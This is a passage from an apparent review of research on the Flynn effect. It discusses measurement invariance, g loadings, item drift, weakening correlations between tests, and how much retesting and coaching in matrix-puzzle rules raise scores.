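| Arithmetic | Verbal | 1.7 (not significant) | −0.5 (not significant) |
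| Digit Span | Verbal | 1.4 (not significant) | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Vocabulary | Verbal | 1.1 (not significant) | −3.3 |
| Object Assembly | Non-verbal | −0.2 (not significant) | −0.9 (not significant) |
| Picture Completion | Non-verbal | −0.8 (not significant) | +1.2 |

Giangrande and colleagues corrected for the number of effects they tested, since some would look significant by chance. They describe the departures from the prediction as small to moderate overall, but a few are as large as the Flynn effect. Vocabulary fell short of the prediction by 3.3 points a decade, while Coding, in which children copy symbols under a time limit, exceeded it by the same amount.

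Some rows of the table are hard to reconcile. Picture Completion, in which the child spots what is missing from a drawing, showed no significant rise when modelled alone. If general ability was rising by three points a decade, a flat subtest should be below the prediction, but this one is above it. Conversely, Similarities has one of the larger rises in the third column but falls below the prediction in the last. The two models treat repeated testing and changes of edition differently, so the columns need not match exactly, but one would not expect the order of the subtests to change this much.

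The factor model's poor fit may be part of the reason. Its comparative fit index was about 0.62, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. The index is 1 when a model reproduces the data perfectly and 0 when it does no better than assuming that all the scores are unrelated. Another common measure of fit was only just outside its usual limit. Giangrande and colleagues point out that these limits come from much simpler models, but they still interpret the results cautiously. They also assumed, without checking, that the tests were invariant across birth cohorts and ages, so the Louisville study cannot rule out changes in loadings like those in Estonia and Norway.

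### A fall in reasoning scores in Germany

Scores on figure puzzles rose more than any others in many twentieth-century studies, but in Germany they have recently fallen. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) compared 19,474 pupils, mostly aged 15 or 16, who took the same kind of test in 2012, 2018 or 2022. The pupils came from the nationally representative German samples for PISA, an international survey of school achievement. They had 14 minutes to complete 16 items. Each item showed a sequence of three geometric figures, and pupils had to work out the rule and pick the next two.

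The average raw score fell by 0.38 SD between 2012 and 2022, and average latent ability fell by 0.34 SD, or about 5 IQ points. The decline did not differ significantly between boys and girls. The loadings, item difficulties and residual variances passed the test of invariance, so the researchers interpret the decline as a real loss of ability. They speculate that phones and computers have displaced activities that exercise this kind of reasoning, such as reading maps, doing puzzles and drawing, but they had no data on how the pupils spent their time.

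The switch from paper to computer is another possible explanation for the fall. Pupils took the test on paper in 2012 and on a computer in 2018 and 2022. About three-quarters of the fall in latent ability, and an even larger share of the fall in raw scores, happened between 2012 and 2018. Oberleiter and colleagues argue that invariance rules out the change of format as a cause. But if working on a screen made all 16 puzzles harder in much the same way, for instance because pupils could no longer scribble on the figures, no single item would stand out and the model would show a loss of ability. The small drop of 0.8 to 1.4 IQ points from 2018 to 2022, when the format stayed the same, is better evidence of a real decline.

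Even if the whole decline is real, it is a decline in figural reasoning. The German analysis includes no verbal or numerical tests, so it can't show whether general ability fell too. Results from Norwegian conscripts suggest caution, since their scores on figure matrices held roughly steady after the peak while their scores on words and numbers fell. Oberleiter and colleagues also cite work on other recent samples in which knowledge and learning efficiency improved while working memory and spatial orientation declined. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a University of Vienna meta-analysis covering 1909 to 2025, likewise finds that the changes differ across domains. It also reports that limited measurement invariance restricts how far these changes can be interpreted.

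### Why the studies disagree

Nearly all researchers who compared several subtests found that a rise in general ability could not account for every gain. They disagree about what remains when the unusual subtests are excluded. Wicherts and colleagues found that several abilities had risen, Benson and colleagues saw some evidence of an increase, and Nordmo and colleagues found no contribution from the general factor. Differences between countries and periods may explain part of the disagreement, but the studies also used different methods.

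The choice of latent variables affects what counts as a test-specific gain. Giangrande and colleagues used a single general factor (g) for all eleven subtests. Birth date had clear direct effects on six subtests, with scores higher than predicted on three non-verbal subtests and lower than predicted on three verbal ones. A model with separate verbal and non-verbal factors might explain much of this pattern as a larger rise in broad non-verbal ability. The extra points on Coding and Picture Arrangement would then count partly as a gain in ability, though still not as a gain in g. Giangrande and colleagues think such a model might fit better, but they expect the subtests would still depart from it.

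It is risky to compare the Louisville results directly with those for the Dutch WAIS, because Wicherts and colleagues' latent variables were narrower than g. When they report that a latent average rose, they mean the average of something like verbal or non-verbal ability. Both studies could be right if most of the rise was in these broad abilities, with a smaller part common to all the tests and another part specific to single subtests.

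Sample size also determines how small a departure researchers can detect. In the Louisville sample of 1,187 children, the direct effect of birth date on Comprehension was not significant, but the margin of error runs from about −0.1 to +1.6 IQ points a decade. The upper end would be half the size of the whole Flynn effect, so the result does not rule out a shift that would matter over a generation.

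In very large samples the problem is the opposite, since even trivial departures from invariance become significant. Researchers therefore often rely on fit indices instead, as the German study did. When Oberleiter and colleagues required the items to work identically in all three years, the comparative fit index fell from 0.968 to 0.964. They had decided to accept any fall of up to 0.01, so they accepted invariance. But chi-square, the usual measure of misfit in a significance test, rose by 203 for 32 additional restrictions. If the restrictions held exactly, it should have risen by about 32, and by more than 46 only one time in twenty. Simple subtraction is not quite the right calculation for items scored as right or wrong, but with a gap this wide, a significance test would almost certainly have rejected invariance.

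The looser standard seems reasonable here, because the raw scores and the latent averages fell by similar amounts. But a researcher who relied on significance tests would have called the same German data non-invariant. So some of the disagreement about whether tests are invariant across generations may be about how strict the standard should be.

The choice of which intercepts to free has the most direct effect on the estimated rise in ability. With the Dutch WAIS, the model fitted after Wicherts and colleagues freed the intercepts of two subtests, and the remaining subtests gave consistent estimates of the rise. This consistency lends the estimate some support, although the remaining subtests could share a source of bias, such as greater familiarity with timed tests. In Louisville, each direct effect depends on ten other subtests that may themselves be biased. In Norway, if the matrices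 intercept is freed, the estimate depends on two tests, one with doubtful vocabulary and the other with outdated arithmetic. A researcher who trusted the matrices instead would conclude that general ability had risen considerably by 1993 and that the vocabulary and arithmetic items had become harder.

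## Evidence from g loadings, single items and correlations between tests

Factor models depend on debatable choices, such as which intercepts to free, and many researchers have used simpler evidence to judge the Flynn effect. They check whether scores rose most on the tests with the highest g loadings, which questions became easier, or whether different tests still correlate as strongly as before.

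### Gains and g loadings

The method of correlated vectors, which correlates the g loadings of tests with the gains on them, has mostly given weak negative correlations. In *The secular rise in IQs in the Netherlands* (2007), te Nijenhuis and van der Flier found small to modest negative correlations in two Dutch test batteries. Their meta-analysis, *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (2013), pooled the studies that reported such a correlation for at least seven subtests, which gave 11 correlations from five papers, covering 16,663 people. After correcting for statistical artefacts, they estimated the true correlation at −0.38.

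Armstrong and Woodley (2014) take this as a sign that the gains are largely environmental, because subtests with higher g loadings also tend to be more heritable. The comparison of Norwegian brothers is more direct evidence of an environmental cause. But an environmental gain can still be general, as in Flynn's example of schools that teach problem-solving.

A correlation of −0.38 is weak evidence of how much g rose, because a rise in g creates only small differences in gains between tests. If g rises by 0.3 SD, or 4.5 IQ points, a test with a loading of 0.8 gains only about 1.4 points more than a test with a loading of 0.5. In the Dutch WAIS data, the largest and smallest subtest gains were almost 15 points apart. With differences that large, the sign of the correlation depends mainly on which tests happened to have gains beyond those from g.

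So it is not surprising that the sign of the correlation between g loadings and score gains varies. In 2001, Colom and two co-authors found a correlation of +0.71 for Spanish scores on the Differential Aptitude Tests. Wicherts and colleagues found +0.60 and +0.58 in two datasets that failed a test of measurement invariance. A researcher who saw only those last two correlations would have concluded that the gains were mainly in g, without knowing that some tests violated invariance.

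The result also depends on how a researcher measures g. The psychologist J. Philippe Rushton argued in 1999 that gains on the Wechsler children's test were not gains in g. Flynn reanalysed the same data, but ranked the subtests by their correlation with Raven's matrices instead of their loadings on the Wechsler test's own general factor, and the correlation with the gains became positive. This ranking favours reasoning subtests, which had gained most. Estonian data yielded a negative correlation, but Wicherts and colleagues found that the loadings of Estonian children's tests had changed between cohorts, so the ranking of the tests may depend on which generation's loadings one uses.

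The pooled estimate of −0.38 counts against the idea that the Flynn effect is purely a rise in g, an idea the factor models had already ruled out. The estimate doesn't show whether g didn't rise at all or rose by five points.

### Questions that became harder or easier

In 1988 Flieller compared French cohorts from 1944 and 1984 on a 64-item test and found differential item functioning in about two-thirds of the items. Because most items were affected, it is hard to say what a difference in total scores means, or even which items shifted.

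A 2015 report found that French scores on the Wechsler adult test had fallen between 1999 and 2009. Gonthier, Grégoire and Besançon (2021) confirmed a decline on five subtests but found no change on the others. In those five, about a quarter of the items were significantly harder for recent test-takers than for equally able people in the original sample. The decline on a subtest correlated 0.95 with its cultural load, which is how much it depends on culture-specific knowledge. They concluded that the scores fell because some questions had become outdated, and that there is no evidence of falling intelligence in France.

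The 0.95 figure comes from the same kind of calculation as the method of correlated vectors, with cultural load in place of g loadings, so by itself it is open to some of the same doubts. It is more convincing because the analysis of single items supports the same conclusion.

Gonthier and Grégoire (2022) then compared the 1989, 1999 and 2009 editions of the French test, using only items that were the same or nearly the same across editions. According to RiotIQ's *Flynn effects are biased by differential item functioning over time*, more than half of these items had changed in difficulty or other properties. Most of the changes were small, but together they hid a Flynn effect between 1989 and 2009. Verbal subtests tended to become harder, while Block Design (copying patterns with coloured blocks) and Matrix Reasoning became easier.

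If people know fewer words in general, their vocabulary really has shrunk, and researchers shouldn't adjust vocabulary test scores to remove that decline. But if a few words have gone out of use while people know the rest as well as ever, the test is out of date. Relying on items that several editions share may understate this kind of drift. Publishers tend to drop questions that have stopped working well, so the shared items may have drifted less than the ones publishers dropped.

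Item results can show that a gain was uneven even without an adjustment for ability. *Putting the Flynn effect under the microscope* reports that on an American mathematics test for children, pass rates on some items rose by ten percentage points or more between 1986 and 2004, while pass rates on others stayed flat or fell. A rise in general ability should make every item easier, so the declines need another explanation, such as a change in what schools taught.

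### How people solve matrix puzzles

Vocabulary questions can go out of date, but matrix puzzles require almost no factual knowledge, so it is less obvious why they have become so much easier. Fox and Mitchum (2013), in *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on "Culture-Free" Tests*, propose that later generations learned a more flexible approach to analogies.

Two letter puzzles illustrate Fox and Mitchum's idea. In "XZ is to QE as XZ is to Q_", matching identical letters gives the answer, E. The puzzle "XYZ is to ZXY as TXT is to YY_" is harder because the two sides have different letters in different places. The solver has to treat X as a member of a pair, not just as X. Every letter on the left appears twice, and so does every letter on the right if the missing one is X. Fox and Mitchum point out that this rule is as familiar as sorting socks. But nothing about the letters suggests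 it, so the solver has to drop a first interpretation and try others.

Fox and Mitchum applied this idea to the 36 puzzles of Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a harder version of the test. Each rule requires a solver to treat certain shapes as equivalent, and they classified the rules by how different those shapes are. At the lowest level, the shapes look alike and occupy corresponding positions, as when the number of dots increases by one from left to right. At the highest level, the shapes differ in both appearance and position. If Fox and Mitchum are right, later generations should have improved mainly on puzzles with dissimilar shapes, and not especially on puzzles that combine many rules.

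Fox and Mitchum compared 2,256 young British adults, tested around 1961, with 1,611 students born around 1990 in several countries. The British group had done well for its time, so the two groups had almost the same average pass rate, 60% and 63%. Overall success therefore can't explain much of the difference in which puzzles people solved. In both groups, puzzles were harder if they had more rules or more dissimilar shapes. But with the other property held constant, the change in pass rates between the groups correlated 0.60 with dissimilarity and only −0.10 with the number of rules. The link with dissimilarity appeared in each of the five student samples.

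The earlier group was also mostly male and consisted of air force recruits, applicants for telephone engineering jobs and trainee teachers, while the later one was mostly female and consisted entirely of students. None of these differences would obviously favour puzzles with dissimilar shapes in particular, but Fox and Mitchum acknowledge that they can't rule out explanations specific to the samples.

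In a second study, Fox and Mitchum gave 32 of the puzzles to 151 students and to 72 older people (average age 73) who were born at about the same time as the British group. This time they also analysed the wrong answers. A wrong answer that contains some of the correct shapes suggests that the person had found some of the rules. Among people with the same total score, the older ones had found more rules. Fox and Mitchum infer that the older people lost more of their points by failing to match dissimilar shapes. But a direct test of this found no difference, perhaps because few of the wrong answers could reveal one. Age may also have affected the results, although Fox and Mitchum know of no theory of ageing that predicts this pattern.

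When they scored the answers as right or wrong, only 5 of the 32 puzzles showed differential item functioning, compared with 18 when they scored the answers by the number of rules found. An ordinary item analysis would therefore have found few problems, even though the two generations seem to have reached the same scores in different ways. The German figure puzzles were found to be invariant, but that analysis may have missed similar differences because Oberleiter and colleagues also scored each item as right or wrong.

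If Fox and Mitchum's account is correct, people learned something broader than a trick for one test. Fox and Mitchum cite an example from Flynn and a co-author, in which a child has to say what dusk and dawn have in common. The child first thinks of getting up and going to bed, then of a half-lit sky, and finally sees that both separate day from night. Rejecting the first idea and looking for a more abstract relation helps on this kind of question and on Raven's, which would explain why scores rose so much on both Similarities and matrices. Such a habit lies between a test-specific skill and a rise in g, because it helps on several tests, but only those that require finding hidden relations.

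Armstrong and Woodley suggest a narrower explanation, comparing the Flynn effect to the gain from retaking a test. They found that gains were larger on tests that people can solve by working out rules, with a correlation of about 0.60 across 14 data points. Both accounts predict large gains on matrices, but they differ on how much a person who has learned to solve matrices should improve on puzzles with unfamiliar rules.

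### Weaker correlations between tests

Several recent studies examine the positive manifold, starting from the idea that people may have become more specialized. The researchers compare this to a decathlete who trains mainly for the high jump. The training may raise the athlete's total score for a while, but their high jump becomes a poorer guide to how well they run or throw. If later generations have specialized in a similar way, scores on different mental tests should correlate less strongly than they once did.

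*Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,392 Austrian residents who took the same six subtests in 2005, 2011 or 2018. Scores rose on every subtest, by 0.66 to 0.91 SD over the whole period. R², an index of the strength of the general factor, fell from 0.908 to 0.901 and then 0.892, but the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers describe the decline as not statistically significant.

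They interpret R² as the share of variance that the general factor explains. But a general factor usually explains 40 to 60% of the variance, far below the reported values of around 0.9, so R² more likely measures how accurately the six scores together identify a person's level on the factor. If so, and if all six subtests had equal loadings, the average correlation between them would have dropped from about 0.62 to 0.58.

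The evidence for a decline is stronger in *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024), which compared two German-speaking samples from 2005 and 2024, totaling 1,267 people. R² fell by 0.037 to 0.066, depending on the analysis, while scores on all six subtests rose. The gains were largest among people with low scores.

Other groups do not show the same trend. Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues (2025), in *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, studied 204 Austrian Air Force pilots and air traffic controllers from 1992 to 2016. Scores rose on most subtests, but they found no systematic change in the strength of the general factor. This is weak evidence that its strength stayed the same. With only 204 people spread over 25 years, some of the models produced no result. The sample also includes only candidates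 who passed a demanding selection process. Selection on overall ability lowers the correlations between subtests, because someone with a weak score on one must have made up for it on others. This can hide a trend in the wider population.

A much larger study found a slight change in the opposite direction. Andrzejewski, Fries and Pietschnig (2026), in *Executive Function Flynn Effects Are Independent of Psychometric g in Aging Populations*, used survey data on 128,610 people aged 50 or over in 22 countries. Between 2005 and 2022, average scores rose on short tests of memory, word production and arithmetic, and R² rose from 0.841 to 0.850. Not every country took part each time, so changes in the mix of countries could explain some of the increase in R².

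Weaker correlations between tests do not show that average g fell or stood still. A correlation describes how people differ from their cohort's average, so it does not depend on what that average is. If everyone grew five centimetres taller, the correlation between height and shoe size would not change. If everyone's general ability rose by 0.5 SD, scores would rise on every test with a positive loading, but the correlations between the tests would stay the same.

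Correlations between tests can weaken while average g rises. Suppose two tests have g loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, and so correlate at 0.56. Better schooling then raises average ability by 0.5 SD and helps weak students most, which shrinks the variance of ability by 30%. The correlation between the tests drops to 0.47 because people's abilities are closer together and account for less of the variation in scores. This happens even though the tests are unchanged and nobody has become more specialized. It may have happened in the German-speaking samples, where low scorers gained most.

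Specialization would also weaken the correlations, by increasing the part of each score that the general factor does not explain. They would weaken too if a test became too easy to separate the best candidates. The standard deviation on the Austrian verbal comprehension subtest fell from 3.19 to 2.18 points between 2005 and 2018, and the researchers suspect a ceiling effect.

The European survey shows that average scores and the correlations between tests can change independently. The general factor became stronger in Hungary, where scores rose on four of the five tests, and in Israel, where scores fell on word production and repeated subtraction. It became weaker in Greece, where word production scores also fell.

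If a change in correlations comes from a change in loadings like the one in Norway, it can still make average g harder to compare across generations. It is also unclear how far average g rose in Austria, because Andrzejewski and colleagues tested invariance only among the questions within each subtest, not across the six subtests. The difference in education between their samples would also complicate an estimate, since 34% of the 2005 sample had qualified for university or held a degree, compared with 58% of the 2018 sample.

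## Experiments with practice and coaching

Researchers who study practice and coaching know what test-takers did between tests, which nobody can know for whole generations. In the best studies, they assign people to practice or coaching at random. Retests also provide a check on the methods used to interpret score gains, because we have reason to doubt any method that attributes the gain from a second sitting to g.

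### The size of the gains

Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues (2007), in *Retesting in selection*, pooled 50 studies of people who took a cognitive ability test more than once. Across 107 samples and 134,436 people, scores rose by 0.26 SD, or about 4 points on an IQ scale. The gains were larger when people also received coaching and when the second test was identical to the first.

According to Hao, Baird and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests*, a 1984 analysis of 40 studies found that a practice test raised later scores by 0.42 SD if the two tests were identical and by 0.23 SD if they were different versions. This suggests that a little under half of the gain from an identical test comes from seeing the same questions again. The rest may come from knowing the format and how to pace oneself. The split is rough, since the two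 figures may come from groups of people who aren't comparable.

The gains also level off. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) combined 122 studies with 153,185 people and found no further improvement after the third sitting. Hao and colleagues put the total gain in that analysis at about half an SD. *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests* (Scharfen, Jansen and Holling, 2018) covers tests that require people to hold information in mind while using it. It reports that scores rose by 0.28 SD from the first sitting to the second and kept rising until the fourth. The longer people wait between tests, the less they gain. Published estimates of how long the advantage lasts range from about 2 to 13 years.

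Some studies find much larger effects. *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Pallentin, Rummel and Danner, 2026) reports that when 203 people were tested three times, overall scores rose by about 10 IQ points with each retest. Part of the difference may come from measuring performance on a whole battery, because small gains on many tests add up. If ten tests correlate at 0.3 with one another and people gain 0.25 SD on each, the total score rises by 0.41 of its own SD, because people's strengths and weaknesses on different tests partly cancel out and keep the spread of totals relatively small. Gains were largest on memory tasks and smallest on creativity tasks. People's overall rates of improvement did not differ significantly, so a retest might barely change anyone's rank if everybody took one. It would matter much more if only some applicants for a job had seen the test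 before.

Coaching studies need a comparison group, because coached people would probably improve a little anyway. Hao and colleagues pooled 28 experiments and quasi-experiments on large educational tests, such as college admission tests. Students who prepared scored 0.26 SD higher than students who did nothing special, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. The effect depended on whether the preparation included workbooks, test-taking skills and ways of managing emotions. Hao and colleagues found little evidence that sample questions and practice tests made a difference, although practice clearly raises scores on IQ tests. This may be because educational tests cover knowledge, such as algebra, that takes months to learn and that practice tests do not teach.

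Earlier reviews summarized by Hao and colleagues suggest that intelligence tests are easier to coach than the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT). In a 1984 review, coaching raised SAT scores by 0.15 SD and scores on other aptitude and intelligence tests by 0.43 SD. A 1990 review of the SAT found gains of 0.16 SD in mathematics and 0.09 SD in the verbal section. The type of coaching may also matter. In a 1983 review of achievement tests, short test-oriented courses added 0.17 SD, longer programmes with drill added 0.43 SD, and training in broad cognitive skills added 0.66 SD, though the last figure comes from a single study.

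### Gains on tests with high and low g loadings

The best-known evidence that retest gains have little to do with g comes from the method of correlated vectors. Te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier (2007), in *Score gains on g-loaded tests*, applied this method to 64 studies in which 26,990 people in total took a test battery twice without coaching in between. After corrections, the correlation between the tests' g loadings and the gains on them was −1.00. They concluded that the gains contained no g.

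If practice improves only test-specific skills, the factor model predicts a strong negative correlation between tests' g loadings and their score gains. Leaving random error aside, the more a test depends on g, the less its specific skill affects the score. The four invented tests from earlier have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. If practice raised each specific skill by 0.3 of that skill's SD and left g unchanged, scores would rise by 0.18, 0.21, 0.24 and 0.26 SD, and the correlation between loadings and gains would be −0.99.

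But the correlation would hardly change if g had risen too. If practice also raised g by 0.1 SD, the gains would be 0.26, 0.28, 0.30 and 0.31, and the correlation would still be −0.98, although g would account for more than a fifth of the average gain. So even if −1.00 were exactly right, it would not rule out a small rise in g. If the figure is accurate, it is still strong evidence that g does not account for most of the gain.

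The corrections are a reason to doubt the precision of the correlation between g loadings and score gains. Both are estimated with random error, which pulls the observed correlation towards zero, so researchers divide it by a number below 1 that reflects how reliable the two sets of estimates are. They also correct for sampling error and for batteries whose tests all have similar loadings, since a narrow range weakens the correlation. Finally, they correct for the general factor from any one battery being an imperfect measure of g.

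Together, these steps can change the correlation substantially. *What does it take to show IQ gains?* (Branwen, 2014) quotes a later meta-analysis by te Nijenhuis and colleagues that used the same method on Head Start and similar preschool programmes. The average observed correlation across eight data points was −0.51. Most of the corrections brought it to −0.72, and dividing by 0.90 to correct for the imperfect measure of g brought it to −0.80.

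In the retest analysis, the corrected correlation was −1.06, which is impossible because a correlation can't be below −1. Te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier interpreted it as −1.00. An estimate can pass the limit by chance when the true value is close to it, so −1.06 doesn't prove that they made a mistake. But the corrections may also have been too strong, in which case the true value might be −0.9 or −0.7. The negative sign seems much more certain than the exact number.

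The correlation between tests' g loadings and score gains varies widely across individual studies. In Jensen's analysis of practice on an American aptitude battery, it ranged from −0.11 to −0.86. *Practice and Coaching on IQ Tests* (te Nijenhuis, Voskuijl and Schijve, 2001) compared practice alone with coaching and found a correlation of only −0.08 for practice, but −0.87 in both coaching conditions. Taken alone, this study would suggest that coaching helps mainly on tests with low g loadings, while practice helps about equally on all of them.

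The 2007 meta-analysis contradicts the second half of that conclusion, because it covered only plain practice and still found a correlation of −1.00. Te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier attribute virtually all the variation between studies to statistical artefacts. They may be right, since a correlation across a handful of tests is very imprecise. With ten tests, the 95% confidence interval around −0.08 would run from about −0.68 to +0.58. But the same imprecision makes it hard to say whether coaching and practice really differ.

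Tests' g loadings tend to fall after preparation, which is a more direct sign that the gains are test-specific. In the 2001 study, the g loading of the whole battery dropped from 0.53 to 0.49. In another experiment, nine hours of practice lowered the g loading of a moderately complex test from 0.46 to 0.39. Both drops are modest, so the tests kept most of their link to g.

Te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier also studied South Africans who had three hours of training on Raven's matrices. People with low g gained more than people with high g, and gains on individual items correlated −0.39 with the items' g loadings. The item correlation deserves little weight, given Wicherts' objections to using the method on individual items. The larger gains among weaker test-takers are more interesting, because we would expect them if training teaches something that stronger test-takers had already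 worked out.

### Whether a retest measures the same ability

A higher score on a second attempt can be at least as accurate as the first. Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007), in *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests*, distinguish three possible causes of retest gains. The person's ability may have improved, although they consider this unlikely for a complex ability after a mere retest. Anxiety or confusion about the format may have lowered the first score, which would make the second a better measure. Or the person may have learned strategies and remembered questions that help only on this test.

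The last two causes should have opposite effects on the g loading. If anxiety and confusion distorted the first attempt, removing them should make scores depend more on ability and so raise the g loading. If people have memorized questions or tricks, the g loading should fall.

Lievens and colleagues tested this with 941 candidates who took a high-stakes cognitive ability test. They compared first and second attempts, and also groups of candidates on the same occasion. They found no measurement bias at the first sitting. At the second, the factor underlying the scores reflected g less and was more closely related to memory, and the test no longer predicted what it was meant to predict. At least in that setting, this favours memorized questions and tricks over relief from anxiety as the explanation for gains on retesting. People facing a bewildering format for the first time might show the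 reverse.

However, Reeve and Lam reported in 2005 that measurement invariance held across repeated sittings even though scores had risen. Invariance doesn't necessarily mean that the test works as well the second time as the first. Equal loadings alone would be compatible with everyone gaining a fixed number of points on each test for reasons unrelated to ability. If the intercepts are equal as well, the gain appears in the model as a rise in the latent variable. But a retest almost certainly doesn't raise general ability, so it's more likely that people would have learned something that helps on all the tests, such as how to work quickly under a time limit.

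### Teaching the rules behind matrix puzzles

In some coaching experiments, researchers know exactly what the test-takers learned. For *Teaching the underlying rules of figural matrices in a short video increases test scores* (2020), Schneider, Becker and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch either a video of less than 14 minutes that explained a set of rules used to construct matrix puzzles, or an irrelevant video of about the same length. They ran one experiment with 112 psychology students and another with 229 trainee teachers. In both, the students who had learned the rules scored at least 1.19 SD higher on a matrix test straight afterwards, which is about 18 points on an IQ scale. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the average coached student did better than 88% of the uncoached students.

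This is several times the gain from an ordinary retest, and about three times the 5 or 6 points that Neisser treated as a likely upper limit on gains from familiarity with a test. It is also nearly as large as the 21 points that Dutch conscripts gained on Raven's problems over 30 years. The comparison shows that matrix scores can rise by a very large amount without much change in anything else about a person. It doesn't explain the Dutch gain, because nobody showed the conscripts such a video and the tests were different.

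A worked example makes it easier to see why a short lesson helps so much. In this invented puzzle, the test-taker has to fill in the last cell:

| | First cell | Second cell | Third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | circle, triangle | triangle, square | circle, square |
| Row 2 | star, square | star, circle | square, circle |
| Row 3 | cross, triangle | triangle, star | ? |

Someone who has never seen such a puzzle might first guess that the third cell combines the first two. In the first row this would give a circle, a triangle and a square, but the triangle is missing. The solver might then guess that the second cell takes shapes away from the first, but that would leave only the circle and wouldn't explain the square. After that, the solver may notice that the triangle is the only shape in both cells, which suggests that shapes appearing in both cells cancel out. The second row confirms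 this, because the star disappears. In the third row the triangle cancels, so the answer is a cross and a star.

Most of the difficulty lies in giving up the first two ideas and thinking of a third. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning induction, and matrix tests are meant mainly to measure it, according to *The Hagen Matrices Test (HMT)*, the documentation of one such test.

A coached solver already knows four rules:

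- addition, which combines the shapes from both cells
- subtraction, which removes the second cell's shapes from the first
- intersection, which keeps only the shapes found in both cells
- single element addition, which keeps only the shapes found in one of the two cells

For the first row, addition predicts three shapes, subtraction predicts a circle, and intersection predicts a triangle. Only single-element addition gives the right result, a circle and a square. The solver then applies that rule to the last row and reaches the same answer by checking a short list of rules instead of inventing one.

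Writing new puzzles does not prevent this if they use the same rules. *Development and Validation of the Open Matrices Item Bank* describes 220 puzzles, all built from six rules. Other researchers generate puzzles by computer. In the program used for *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects in Cognitive Ability Testing*, the rules determine how hard a puzzle is, while features such as colour and shape vary at random within them. A person who knows the rules has therefore prepared for any new puzzle the program could produce.

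Puzzles often combine several rules, so even a coached solver has to keep track of which shapes belong to which rule and temporarily ignore the other shapes. Researchers disagree about how much of the difficulty this accounts for. *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning* cites an influential account in which working memory largely determines who can solve puzzles with many rules. Later studies of the link between working memory and matrix scores had very mixed results.

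### Which rules are worth teaching

In *Test Preparation in Figural Matrices Tests* (2021), Krautter, Lehmann and colleagues randomly divided 287 people, most of them well educated, into four groups. They taught one group no rules, one the two easy rules (addition and subtraction), one the two difficult rules (intersection and single element addition), and one all four. Everyone then attempted 26 puzzles, which used the rules 76 times in total. People built their answers from a set of 20 symbols instead of choosing from finished answers, so the researchers could tell which rules each person had applied correctly.

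| Rules taught | Easy rules solved (median) | Difficult rules solved (median) | Difficult rules solved (lower quartile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 84% | 40% |
| Easy | 92% | 87% | 62% |
| Difficult | 95% | 95% | 89% |
| All four | 95% | 92% | 79% |

The medians differ little because most people did very well even without a lesson. The lower quartile, the score that a quarter of the group did not exceed, differs more. On the difficult rules, it was 40% without training and 89% after training on those rules.

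People who were taught only the difficult rules also did better on the easy ones. Krautter and colleagues doubt that this is transfer. If people had learned something general about how matrix puzzles work, learning the easy rules should also have helped with the difficult ones, but it did not help significantly. They suggest instead that knowing the difficult rules makes the whole solution easier. The puzzles contained almost three rules on average, so someone who has identified the difficult rule has fewer shapes left to explain.

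Surprisingly, the group that learned only the difficult rules also outperformed the group that learned all four. Krautter and colleagues think the longer lesson may have drawn attention away from the rules that mattered most. Many people scored close to full marks, so the result needs confirmation in a group with more room to improve.

### Why the usual checks miss this kind of coaching

Krautter and colleagues also tested measurement invariance across the four groups, and it held for the loadings, intercepts and residual variances. They correctly conclude that differences in factor structure cannot explain the differences in performance. But in their model, the benefit of a brief lesson then appears as higher latent ability, the usual limitation of analysing only one kind of test.

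Two features of the study made a pass even easier. Krautter and colleagues summed the items into three groups before the analysis, which could have averaged out a larger gain on the difficult rules. With only about 70 people in each condition, a moderate shift in an intercept might also not have been significant.

The gain can also fail to show up in correlations with other tests. In the video experiments, students' scores on an earlier intelligence test correlated with their matrix scores at about 0.55 in the first experiment and 0.40 in the second. Schneider and colleagues found no difference in these correlations between students who had learned the rules and those who had not. Matrix tests thus still ranked coached students reasonably well against one another. But the scores are misleading when an employer compares a coached applicant with an uncoached one, because the video adds about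 18 points to the coached applicant's score.

Even the finding that the correlations did not change is less certain than it looks. If the groups in the first experiment were equal in size, the correlation could have fallen from 0.55 to about 0.25 without the difference being statistically significant.

Coaching also raises scores on number puzzles, though by less. *How to Get Better* (Schneider and Sparfeldt, 2021) used series such as 2, 3, 6, 7, 14, 15, 30, where the steps alternate between adding one and doubling, so the next number is 31. One group of trainee teachers watched a 14-minute video that showed them how to write the step between neighbouring numbers ("+1", "×2") above the series. The other group watched an equally long video about matrices. The first group scored 0.48 SD higher on 71 number series.

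Schneider and Sparfeldt attribute part of this gain to the notes. Students who had watched the number video wrote down steps for more of the puzzles, and a statistical model linked this to about 3.4 additional correct answers. Writing the steps down leaves less to hold in memory and makes a repeating pattern easier to spot. However, students chose whether to take notes, and those who took more also scored higher in the group that had never seen the technique. More able or more motivated students may both take more notes and score higher, so the notes may explain less of the gain than the model suggests.

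## Whether human score gains carried over beyond the test

If practice or coaching made people more able in general, they should also do better at things they did not practise, such as university courses or another publisher's test. This evidence doesn't depend on which intercepts a researcher frees or how closely gains correlate with g loadings. Its weakness is that grades and jobs depend on much besides ability.

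### Second attempts at college admission tests

American college admission tests are convenient for such a check because many students take them twice and later receive college grades. Scores on these tests are closely related to g. *Scholastic Assessment or g?* (2004) found a correlation of 0.82 between 917 people's SAT scores and a general factor from a military aptitude battery. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) found that admission test scores also predicted first-year college grades, about four times as strongly as high school grades did.

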